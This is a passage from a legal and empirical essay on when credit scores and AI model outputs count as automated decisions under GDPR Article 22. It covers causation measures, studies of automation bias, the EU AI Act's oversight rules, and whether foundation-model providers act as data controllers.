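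Even agreement is ambiguous when several models are involved. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of people who received advice from a panel of AIs, counted following the panel's majority as reliance. That is a sensible description of what people did, but it can't show which AI determined their decisions.

Legal scholars have a test for over-determined harm, the NESS test, which stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described it, and Richard Wright worked it out in detail. As *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) restates it, A is a cause of B if there is a set of events such that

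- all of them, including A, actually occurred
- together they are sufficient for B
- without A, the remaining ones are not sufficient for B

For the grade, the set consists of the bad grade and the rule that one bad result leads to rejection. This set is sufficient for rejection, but not without the grade, so the grade is a cause. The gap check is a cause for the same reason.

The test's weak point is the word "sufficient". In Wright's example, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking look sufficient for death, so the test would count the poisoning as a cause of her death, even though David's shot killed her. Wright answers that Pamela also had to be alive when the poison took effect. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, objects that this requirement does not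 follow from the ordinary meaning of "sufficient", and that the test needs explicit equations describing what depends on what. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) gives a formal version of the test that uses such equations.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from equations of this kind and go beyond a yes-or-no answer. They ask how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on A. If the smallest such number is $N$,

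$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

The degree is zero if A is not a cause. When a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote is critical, so each voter's degree is 1/6. When the result is 6 to 5, each winning vote is already critical and has degree 1. In the hiring example, the gap check's result would have to change before the rejection depended on the grade, so $N$ is 1 and each model's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

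The degrees need not add up to one, as Du and Chen (2026) point out in *Audita*, where they use the same measure to trace harm in groups of AI agents. If the software rejects candidates only when both results are bad, each model has degree 1 and the total is 2. Because the degrees are not shares, a court could not take a degree of 1/2 to mean that each supplier owes half the damages.

The measure would also make a poor legal threshold. If the employer adds a third model that can reject on its own, and it also rejects, each model's degree falls to 1/3, even though the original two work exactly as before. Companies could therefore avoid a rule that applied only at 1/2 or above by adding redundant checks.

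The result also depends on how one describes a model's possible outputs. Wright discusses two polluters who discharge 15 and 13 units of waste when 14 are enough to cause injury. In a hiring equivalent, two models give candidates penalty points, and a total of 14 leads to rejection. If the first model can give only 0 or 15 points, the second model's 13 points never matter, so the second model is not a cause. If the first model could also have given 4 points, the second model's 13 would have been decisive in that case, and on the account in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* the second model is a cause. The points actually given are the same in both versions. Halpern himself calls the degree of responsibility "admittedly a naive definition" and discusses alternatives, such as giving the factors different weights.

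The order of events matters too. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw a stone at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, but her throw is not a but-for cause, because Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Chockler and Halpern, who use this example, give a definition that correctly counts Suzy's throw as a cause, as long as the equations include whose stone hit.

The same thing happens at lender 1 if its software refuses low scorers before an employee looks at their applications. Employees would have refused most of those applicants too, but no employee assessed them. The score caused their refusals in the way Suzy caused the bottle to break. This is a good reason not to make a but-for test the only test under Article 22. Otherwise a lender could avoid the safeguards by saying that its employees would have refused the applicant anyway, even though none of them assessed the application.

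Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is a person's expected degree of responsibility given what they knew. Suppose ten marksmen fire and none of them knows which one has the only live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10. A credit agency that does not know which of its customers follow its scores is in a similar position. Chockler and Halpern add that what someone should have known may matter more for legal purposes. By that standard, an agency could not reduce its blame by never asking its customers.

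### The trouble with accurate scores

A more accurate score agrees more often with a careful reviewer, so a test of agreement would make it look more determinative even if it had no influence. Suppose an employee judges 90 per cent of applications correctly without ever seeing a score. If a score is right 70 per cent of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the employee's, the two agree in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66 per cent of cases. If the agency improves the score to 95 per cent accuracy, they agree in 86 per cent. Such a test would give an agency that wanted to stay outside Article 22 a reason to sell less accurate scores.

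This objection rules out the agreement rate as a test, so researchers who study how people use AI advice look at cases in which the person and the AI disagree. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes the agreement fraction from the switch fraction, which measures how often people change an initial decision after seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that one cannot infer reliance when the initial decision already matches the advice.

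Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define the level of reliance as the probability that the final decision follows the AI when the person's own judgement differed from it:

$$\gamma = \Pr[\,a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}\,]$$

Here $a$ is the final decision, $y^{AI}$ is the AI's recommendation, and $y^{H}$ is the person's judgement before seeing that recommendation. If $y^{AI}$ and $y^{H}$ never differ, $\gamma$ is undefined.

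When nobody has recorded those earlier judgements, researchers can estimate them from a control group. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares the decisions of people who received advice with those of people who did not, case by case, and divides the difference by the share of the control group that disagreed with the AI. The same method works for the two lenders' groups if the scores only moved decisions towards what they recommended. Without scores, lender 1 would have accepted 60 low scorers, and the scores turned 51 of those acceptances (85 per cent) into refusals. For lender 2, the scores turned 201 of 210 (96 per cent) into refusals.

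The two lenders look much more alike on this measure. Both nearly always follow a low score that contradicts their own view, though lender 1 rarely disagrees with a low score. A judge could reasonably conclude that both draw strongly on low scores. High scores had less influence at lender 1, which accepted only 14 of the 84 high scorers it would otherwise have refused, compared with 140 of 210 at lender 2.

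Accuracy still affects reliance, because people have good reason to follow a score that is usually right. The objection has less force here, since Article 22 does not require that anyone relied on a score by mistake, and an applicant whom a bank rejects because of an accurate score needs an explanation as much as anyone else.

For the same reason, a court should not confuse strong reliance with over-reliance. Guo and colleagues compare people's actual reliance with the level an ideally rational person would choose given the same information, and they call anything above that level over-reliance. They then separate the losses caused by following the AI too often or too seldom overall from those caused by following it in the wrong cases, which can happen even when someone accepts the right number of recommendations. These distinctions can help a bank improve its decisions, and they may bear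 on whether its employees were careless. They do not show who made the decision, because even total reliance can be appropriate.

Later work in the same tradition measures the value of the information in a score. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) measures how much the score could reduce expected losses if people used it optimally. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures what an AI adds to the information people already have, both on average and in a single case. Neither measure depends on how people actually behave. A score calculated entirely from the bank's own files might add no new information, but a tired employee might still follow it every time.

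Not every output leads to a yes or a no. The Wiesbaden court found that a score normally determines "whether and how" a company will contract with someone, so it can also affect an interest rate or a deposit. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) identifies the weight of advice as the one common measure that also works for numbers. It divides the distance a person moved by the distance the advice suggested:

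$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

If an employee would have charged 8 per cent interest, the software recommends 12 and the employee settles on 11, the weight of advice is 3/4. The approval rate could stay the same while many customers paid more because of their scores.

### Who has the data

| Measure | What one needs | Who could supply it |
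|---|---|---|
| Agreement and override rates | Scores and final decisions | The lender |
| Switch fraction, reliance level, weight of advice | The employee's own judgement before seeing the score | The lender, if it records this |
| Influence when withholding the score | Decisions on comparable cases with hidden scores | The lender and the agency together |
| Influence when reversing the score | The lender's decision rule, or test files with altered scores | The lender |
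| Over-reliance and value of information | All relevant information at the time, and whether people repaid | The lender and the agency, each in part |
| NESS and degree of responsibility | Every relevant output and the rule that combines them | Whoever runs the whole process |

Applicants are not listed in the last column. They may have only a refusal letter, the time it arrived and a copy of their score, which is why the German presumption of influence matters so much to them. Agencies are not much better off, because they know which scores they sent but usually not what the recipients did with them.

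Some of these data may not exist. If an employee sees the score and the application at the same time, there is no earlier judgement to record. A lender can ask employees to decide before they see the score, but this may reduce the influence the lender is trying to measure. Guo and colleagues expect such a step to keep people from simply adopting the AI's recommendation.

Measures that depend on whether a decision was correct also suffer from missing outcomes. For example, nobody finds out whether an applicant would have repaid a loan that the bank refused. Ben-Michael and colleagues face the same problem with bail and show that researchers can still use a randomised trial to find out whether a tool changed the rate of wrong decisions, though not what that rate is. Courts need to know whether decisions were correct only when judging whether a score's influence was beneficial, not when judging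 whether the score was influential.

Automated steps are easier to test than people if someone kept the records. Du and Chen propose signing and storing every message between agents, then rerunning the process with a suspected cause removed. The result is exact only if the same version of each model is still available and runs the same way each time. If a provider hosts a model and its runs vary, the method gives only statistical evidence from repeated runs.

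A lender has most of what it needs to measure how much it relies on its supplier's scores, but it may prefer not to find out. A trial that showed strong influence would be evidence that the scores, and perhaps the lender's own refusals, fall under Article 22. Unless a court or a data protection authority orders such a trial, the agreement rate may be the only figure available.

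## How far do people follow scores and model recommendations?

Privacy concerns make it "almost impossible" for researchers to get data on how recruiters use AI recommendations in real hiring decisions, according to the computer scientist Aylin Caliskan in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Her team instead built an experiment that resembles chain B.

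In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen CVs for 16 occupations. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good CVs, and the fifth was unqualified. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control how strongly these favoured one group.

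For well-paid jobs such as nurse practitioner, participants who saw no recommendations chose more white than non-white candidates 49.3 per cent of the time. The share rose to 90.4 per cent when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9.3 per cent when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the AI's bias was milder, based on tests of three real language models, participants favoured white candidates about as often as the AI did.

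The experiment measures influence as well as agreement, because it shows what people chose without a recommendation. A one-sided recommendation changed which group got the majority in at least 40 per cent of scenarios, compared with no recommendation. Reversing the recommendation changed it in at least 81 per cent. Participants without recommendations already chose the favoured majority about half the time, which limits how high the first figure could be. If the recommendations only moved people towards the favoured group, about four in five of those who would have chosen differently followed the AI.

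These figures probably overstate how often people would follow the AI when candidates differ in quality. Someone choosing between equally good CVs gives up nothing by following the AI, so the recommendation works as a tie-breaker. The participants came from an online survey platform and were not professional recruiters. The researchers had to discard about a third of the trials, some because participants picked the unqualified candidate and others because of an error in the simulated recommendations.

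People with a low opinion of the AI were still sometimes influenced by it. Participants who considered the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by 4 per cent on average when a strong bias matched a common racial stereotype, but by 49.3 per cent when it contradicted the stereotype. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotypical bias was more obvious.

### Professionals who often disagreed with the AI

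A larger experiment with professionals found much less agreement. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional made twelve decisions, choosing between two applicants for a job or a loan each time. The applicants were real people who had earlier done an adding task or played a lending game, and the researchers paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

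About a third of the professionals decided without AI grades. Another third saw grades from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from one that used both. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI.

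The grades still had an effect. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, while those who saw grades from the AI that preferred men favoured men. So an AI that people followed only slightly more often than chance reversed the direction of discrimination across the group. That reversal could matter a great deal under disparate impact law, but it would be hard to say that these professionals drew strongly on the grades in any one case.

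The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why their results are so far apart. The professionals had a financial reason to choose well, and their applicants differed visibly in age, education, income and interview score. The professionals had also stated their own preferences before they saw any grades. The American participants had little information besides the recommendation, and they had about a minute for each qualified candidate. The recruiter in chain B, who spends four minutes on each CV, has more time than they did but may not have much more information.

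### Right and wrong medical advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan in mid-2025, of how wrong advice affects diagnosis. In the trial, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received its unaltered recommendations, and for the other half the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. About 70 per cent of the physicians chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with the flawed advice.

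Because only half the cases contained errors, the gap in those cases was probably about twice as large, close to 30 percentage points. That is a big effect, given that the physicians could ignore the advice, had other reference material and had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output. But both groups had access to AI advice, so the trial measures the influence of wrong advice compared with right advice, and does not show what the physicians would have decided alone.

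*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in a study of 223 health professionals, incorrect AI recommendations reduced participants' accuracy significantly below the level they reached without AI.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists were even more susceptible. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

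Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

Doctors also ignore good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. The doctors would presumably have scored higher if they had consistently followed it.

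*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers trained a classifier to tell whether a doctor's notes were written with a chatbot's help. The classifier did little better than chance, which the researchers regard as compelling evidence that the doctors did not directly adopt what the chatbot wrote. The result makes a uniform shift in treatment unlikely. It is weaker evidence about individual patients, because the chatbot could have led to more tests for some and fewer for others without changing the overall pattern.

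### Child protection workers and judges

Call screeners in Allegheny County decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report's risk from 1 to 20. A software fault then produced wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

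The screeners had heard the allegation and could look up the family's records, so they had ways to notice that a score did not fit. The finding is mostly about whether screeners agreed with the scores. It shows that they did not follow scores blindly, but not how often a score changed their decisions. The fault also did not affect families at random, and most of the scores that screeners saw were equal or very close to the right ones. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues report that screening decisions changed markedly after the tool arrived, which is some evidence that it influenced screeners.

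A later study, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), used random assignment and also included data on what happened to the children. It took place in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers discuss each report and decide together. From November 2020 to March 2022, the teams could see a risk score for a random selection of families. The trial covered 4,681 children, and the teams consulted the score in at least 73 per cent of the decisions for which it was available.

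Children in families whose scores were available had 21 per cent fewer injury-related hospital admissions. The teams investigated more of the children who were later harmed and fewer of those in better health, but the overall rate of investigations stayed the same and they did not investigate more children with high scores. The score was based mostly on past contact with child protection services and did not include the current allegation. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score led teams to discuss things it did not take into account, such as recent changes in the family.

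Both measures from the previous section have trouble with this kind of influence. The agreement rate could miss it, because the teams did not move towards the score. Counterfactual influence would count it, even though a team that reads a high score, discusses the family's circumstances and decides against an investigation has not let the score determine the outcome. A court would need to ask why the decision changed as well as whether it did. The result may also depend on the setting, where five people had to agree and had heard the full allegation before anyone looked up the score.

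Judges who use the same tool can differ greatly in how much they rely on it. Virginia judges varied widely in whether and how they followed risk assessments, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023). Kentucky judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a consensus that uneven compliance largely explains why such tools reduced imprisonment less than their supporters had hoped.

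Much of this research, including what Grimon and Mills cite from the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, measures the effect of a score only near a threshold. Defendants just above and just below a cut-off are otherwise similar, so comparing them can show whether the score influenced decisions, but the result may not hold for very high or very low scores. Grimon and Mills also cite research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang as evidence that some overrides are questionable and that experts partly corrected an algorithm's biases. A high override rate is therefore compatible with better or worse decisions.

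Job-centre clerks in Poland rarely changed the profile that a computer system assigned to an unemployed person, though they were allowed to. This alone doesn't show that the clerks deferred to the system, since they may have thought most of the profiles were right.

### What raises or lowers reliance

Time is the easiest factor for an employer to change. Citing earlier studies, De-Arteaga and colleagues report that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a review of aviation, medical and military research that found people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. Wilson and colleagues gave everyone a tight four-minute limit, so finding out how much of the effect came from the limit would require repeating their experiment with a longer one, such as ten minutes.

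The other information a reviewer has seems to matter at least as much. The child protection workers knew what the caller had alleged, while a bank employee who sees only a score and a name has no reason to disagree with the score. Laboratory studies may be misleading about this. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, criticises such studies for giving participants the same kinds of relevant information in every case. Real files also contain irrelevant details and occasional surprises, which can lead a reviewer to make good or bad corrections.

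Extra work can also discourage people from disagreeing with a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If a bank makes employees write a memo when they approve a loan despite a low credit score, but not when they follow the score, it probably increases the score's influence.

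De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that social accountability, or having to answer to others for the result, reduces automation bias. The bank could therefore ask employees for reasons in every case, whether or not they agreed with the score. An approval requirement does not always stop people from overriding a score when they have good grounds, as the Allegheny screeners show.

Experience only partly protected the radiologists. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with 20 radiology residents, also found that training level had a strong protective effect. People also rely less on an algorithm after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake, and frequent false alarms can lead them to stop using a system. A lender might therefore trust its scores more if it bought them during a good year than if it had just lost money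 on them.

How the output is displayed has less predictable effects. Explanations can increase over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. An explanation such as "two-year gap in employment" might help a recruiter, who can check the CV for the gap, while "weak cultural fit" would be much harder to verify. Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation also reduces over-reliance.

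Language models add fluent text to what used to be a number. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* states that such text makes advice seem more credible. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but says the studies it identified did not test it directly. The experiments described here do not settle the question because none of them compared a fluent recommendation with a bare grade that had the same content.

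### Automation bias in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much, in its rules for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and "remain aware" that they may have this tendency. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties will apply to hiring and credit systems once the high-risk rules take effect for those fields.

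Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this division does not match the causes of the problem. The developer controls the interface and instructions, while the deployer controls the workload, training and working environment, yet Article 26 does not mention automation bias. They think Article 26 could plausibly be read to include a duty to raise awareness too, at least for the causes that the deployer controls.

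They also expect the rule to be hard to enforce. A single decision rarely shows that someone was biased, because a person can agree with a wrong recommendation for other reasons. Re-enacting the process as an experiment would usually cost too much. They consider expert testimony the most practical evidence. For example, a psychologist could examine time stamps for signs that reviewers were not paying attention.

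The experiments give reason to doubt that awareness is enough to stop people following flawed recommendations. The physicians in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI output critically, but wrong advice still misled them, though the trial had no untrained group to show whether the training helped. In the hiring experiment, some participants took a test of unconscious associations before they read the CVs. The University of Washington reports that this reduced bias by 13 per cent, but the paper describes a trend in which no individual comparison was statistically significant.

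Laux and Ruschemeier argue that meeting the AI Act's oversight rules would not allow a bank or an employer to say that Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies. The Act regulates how companies design a system and organise its oversight, whereas the SCHUFA test concerns how strongly the final decision drew on the automated output. An employee can be trained, aware of automation bias and free to disagree, and still follow the score almost every time.

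Their argument that the score counts as a decision is convincing, but the bank's refusal can still fall outside Article 22 if an employee genuinely assesses the application. Good oversight can also reduce how much the bank relies on the score in practice, and then the score may not count as a decision either.

Automation bias is also narrower than determinative influence, because it covers only excessive reliance. A bank that uses a highly accurate score could show that its staff are free of automation bias even though the score determines most of its refusals.

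Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reports that the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing because judges kept their discretion over how to use them. Having that discretion doesn't limit how much a score influences a judge. Participants in the Washington experiment were free to choose any three candidates, but in the most one-sided scenarios they still favoured the AI's preferred group about 90 per cent of the time.

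### The same score at two banks

Suppose a credit agency sells the same score to two banks. At the first, employees have two minutes for each application, see the score at the top of the screen and must write a memo to approve a loan despite a low score. At the second, employees read the applicant's bank statements and record a provisional decision before they see the score. The evidence suggests that employees at the first bank will follow the score much more often when it conflicts with what they would otherwise have decided. A court could reasonably find that the score plays a determining role at the first bank but not at the second.

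The agency controls some of these factors. It can explain its scores in terms that are easy to check, avoid labels such as "reject", and advise banks to show the score late in the process. It does not control the banks' staffing levels, which other documents employees read, or whether managers criticise them for bad loans. If the second bank dismisses half its loan officers in March and the rest start to skip the bank statements, the score may become a decision in April even though the agency has changed nothing.

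Reliance can differ just as much within one bank. A new employee and a colleague with twenty years' experience may use the score very differently, as the radiologists did with their suggestions. An average for the whole bank would hide this difference, and an applicant usually does not know which of the two handled the file. Under the German presumption, a refused applicant does not have to find this out at the start. But if the agency undermines the presumption with evidence of the bank's usual practice, the applicant may need to know how that particular employee reached the decision.

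## Is the maker of a foundation model a decision-maker under data protection law?

In chain B, the recruiter rejected a candidate whose grade of three came from a foundation model's reply. If the recruiter follows nearly every grade, the reply seems to play the "determining role" that made SCHUFA's score a decision. But Article 22 imposes its duties on controllers, so the model's provider has those duties only if it controls the processing of the candidate's data, alone or with others.

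The SCHUFA case did not test this point, because the question put to the CJEU already treated SCHUFA as a controller. Some commentators overlook this. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a 2024 law firm note, concludes that Article 22 could in principle cover a service provider whenever a customer draws strongly on its automated output in dealing with someone's contract. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* reads the judgment as opening the way to a general duty to explain AI "in credit risk scoring and elsewhere". Both are right about suppliers that are controllers, as credit agencies are, but they go further than the judgment when applied to a supplier that only handles data on a customer's behalf.

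### Influence does not make a controller

Article 22 leaves a little doubt about whom it binds. Its first paragraph gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions but doesn't name who must respect it. However, the paragraphs on exceptions and safeguards refer to the controller, as do the duties to inform people and to explain decisions. If the prohibition also bound processors directly, they would face a ban whose exceptions and safeguards were written for controllers.

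A controller determines the purposes and means of processing, but few customers choose every technical detail of a service they buy. The European Data Protection Board's 2021 guidelines on controllers and processors therefore distinguish essential means, which the controller must decide, from practical matters such as the software, which a processor may choose. The essential means include which data to process, about whom, for how long and who may see them. So an employer remains a controller even if it does not know how the model works, and designing the model does not by itself make the provider a controller.

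This distinction works better for storing data than for scoring people. The candidate in chain B probably cares more about whether a two-year gap lowers the score by one point or five than about how long someone keeps the CV. The guidelines' examples do not make clear whether that weighting is an essential means or just a feature of the software. If it is a software feature, a company could devise every criterion used to decide who gets an interview and still be a processor. If it is an essential means, a provider whose model supplies its own criteria looks much more like a controller.

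Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that determines the purposes and means of processing itself counts as a controller for that processing. A provider that kept the candidate's CV to train its next model, without the employer's instructions, would be a controller of the training. It would need its own lawful ground and would have to inform the candidate. But the training is a separate operation from the grading, so the candidate would not learn from any of this why the grade was three.

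### Control without seeing the data

Two or more organisations can also be joint controllers if they determine the purposes and means together. They must agree on who handles which duties, but a person can exercise their rights against each of them. Joint control would therefore help the candidate a good deal. The Court of Justice has interpreted it broadly in three judgments.

In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a German education company ran a fan page on Facebook. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics, which the company could tailor by choosing the kinds of visitor that interested it. The Court held that the company was a joint controller even though it never saw the visitors' personal data. It added that joint controllers need not be equally responsible.

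*Fashion ID* (2019) concerned a clothing shop that put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it. The shop was a joint controller for collecting and transmitting the data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards.

*IAB Europe* (2024) is the closest case to that of a foundation-model provider, because it concerned an advertising industry association upstream of many companies it did not run. The association had written a standard for recording whether internet users consent to personalised advertising, with binding rules and technical specifications for its members. The Court held that the association could be a joint controller for recording those preferences, even without access to the data, if it influenced the processing for its own purposes and so determined the purposes and means together with its members.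 It was not automatically responsible for what others later did with the preferences. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership groups this judgment with SCHUFA as part of a trend that expands the GDPR's scope.

Under these cases, a provider can't escape joint control just by showing that it never looks at the CVs. The cases also require a separate analysis for each operation. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from the European Data Protection Board, takes that approach to the collection of training data and calls for a case-by-case assessment of each organisation's role. A provider may well be a controller when it gathers text to train a model, but that does not make it a controller when an employer later uses the model to grade someone.

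The provider's best answer to these cases is that it has no comparable purpose. The education company wanted an audience for its page, the shop wanted publicity for its goods, and the association wanted its members to record consent in a particular way, so each had a reason to want the specific processing at issue. The provider wants customers to use its model, but its business does not depend on whether they grade CVs or sort invoices. If earning money from whatever customers do were a sufficient purpose, every cloud storage company would be a joint controller of everything its customers store, and hardly any processors would be left.

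### SCHUFA and four kinds of provider

Foundation-model companies offer their models in several ways, and some of these resemble SCHUFA's business much more than others.

| | SCHUFA | General paid access | Provider's own hiring or credit product | Model that a customer fine-tunes | Downloadable weights that others run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for this kind of decision? | Yes | No | Yes | By the customer's adaptation | No |
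| Knows of the use? | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Often | Rarely |
| Has its own data on the person? | Yes | Usually not | Depends on the product | Usually not | Usually not |
| Chooses the criteria? | Yes | Where the prompt leaves them open | Largely | Partly; the customer's examples matter most | Where the prompt leaves them open |
| Alone has the logic? | Yes | Partly; customers can test the model | Largely | Partly; customers can test the model | No; the user has the weights too |
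| Paid for this use? | Yes | Paid the same for any use | Yes | For training and running the model | Often not paid |
| Most likely role | Controller | Processor | Processor or controller | Processor | No role in the use |

Payment is the weakest evidence of control, because processors are paid too. Knowledge of the use is also weak evidence, because Article 28 requires a processor's contract to state the nature and purpose of the processing, so a processor is supposed to know what its customer is doing.

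Holding its own data on the person is much stronger evidence that a company is a decision-maker. SCHUFA decided for itself whose data to collect and why. It had a file on OQ before any bank asked about her, and it kept the file to sell scores to any company that wanted one.

Under **general paid access**, the developer sends the CV to the model in a prompt, and the provider returns a reply. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), treats outside services that receive personal data in this way as processors. In chain B the provider would usually be a sub-processor, since the developer is working for the employer. The provider may store prompts for a while to detect misuse, which is arguably a purpose of its own, but this is again a separate operation from grading the candidate.

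If the provider sells its own hiring tool directly to employers, it has designed the output for hiring decisions and probably chosen most of the criteria. It can still be a processor if it grades only the CVs an employer sends, for that employer's vacancy. The European Data Protection Board's 2021 guidelines describe a recruitment firm that searches both a client's applicants and its own database for candidates. Under the guidelines, the firm and the client are joint controllers for the matching. A provider whose hiring tool used what candidates had told its consumer chatbot would be in a similar position, with the added problem that the candidates had shared that information for other reasons. A provider that built files on borrowers and sold predictions of repayment would be a credit agency using a newer statistical method.

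A customer may fine-tune a foundation model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. An employer might upload 20,000 old applications along with their outcomes. If its recruiters used to reject people with career gaps, the new version will probably learn to do so too. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership distinguishes between scores from a supplier's own model and "customer scores", which the customer helps to shape. The fine-tuned model's scores belong in the second group. The provider runs the training and hosts the result on the employer's behalf, so it is a processor for both. The original model will still influence the scores in ways that neither company may have measured, but the employer chose the examples and so had much more say in the criteria than OQ's bank had in SCHUFA's formula.

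**Downloadable weights.** If the employer runs the model on its own computers, the provider receives no CV, sends no reply and may not know that the employer exists. The AEPD considers that no further question of roles arises when an organisation runs an agent entirely locally, and the same should hold for the model inside it. *IAB Europe* shows that a joint controller need not have access to the data, but it does not change this conclusion, because the advertising association in that case had rules for the particular processing and could act against members who broke them. A company that publishes weights may attach a licence, but it can't take back copies that others have downloaded.

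The European Data Protection Board said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. This complicates the analysis for both hosted and downloaded models. If newspapers reported a candidate's bankruptcy, a model trained on those reports might associate the candidate's name with bankruptcy and lower the grade. The employer would then be using information about the candidate that came from the provider's training data. This makes the provider look a little more like SCHUFA, but only for candidates whose names the model links to such information, and the provider still did not choose to assess any of them.

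### The application developer

The developer of the screening product resembles SCHUFA more than the provider does, because it built the product for hiring, gets paid for that use, wrote the instructions and chose the scale from one to ten. But unlike SCHUFA, it usually has no file on the candidate and receives the CV from an employer that wants help filling one vacancy. If it does nothing else with the CV, it has a good argument that it is a processor.

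That argument fails once the developer uses what it has learned from other customers. For example, it might see that the candidate has applied to nine other employers that use its product, and lower the grade for "low commitment". The employer did not supply that information or ask for the criterion. The developer chose which data to use, and it used other employers' applications for a purpose those employers had not set. It would therefore be a controller, alone or jointly, and if the recruiter drew strongly on the grade, the grade would be the developer's decision under the SCHUFA test.

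Cases in which the developer supplies the criteria but no data are harder. Some employers can read and change the instructions, for example by telling the model to ignore gaps in employment, while others get only a number. Employers who get only a number have chosen a product, but they can hardly be said to have chosen how to assess candidates. Under the 2021 guidelines, a customer who buys a standard service must receive a detailed description of it and approve how it works. An employer that never got such a description has failed in its own duties, but that does not automatically make the developer a controller.

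A court could borrow the distinction from the American cases, in which it mattered whether the software applied the customer's criteria or the supplier's. If the developer sets the criteria, hides them and sells the same grade to every employer, the better reading is that the developer is a joint controller, because it has decided the part of the processing that affects the candidate most. The foundation-model provider is less closely connected to the candidate, because the developer's instructions come between them.

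### Does the gap in protection return?

The first argument for covering the provider is the CJEU's concern about missing explanations. Neither the employer nor the developer can explain how the model turned a CV into a score of three, and if the provider is only a processor, the candidate has no right of access against it. The second argument is that the provider has influence no single employer has. Many developers may build hiring products on its model, so a candidate could face the same preferences at hundreds of employers, and only the provider can change them in the underlying model.

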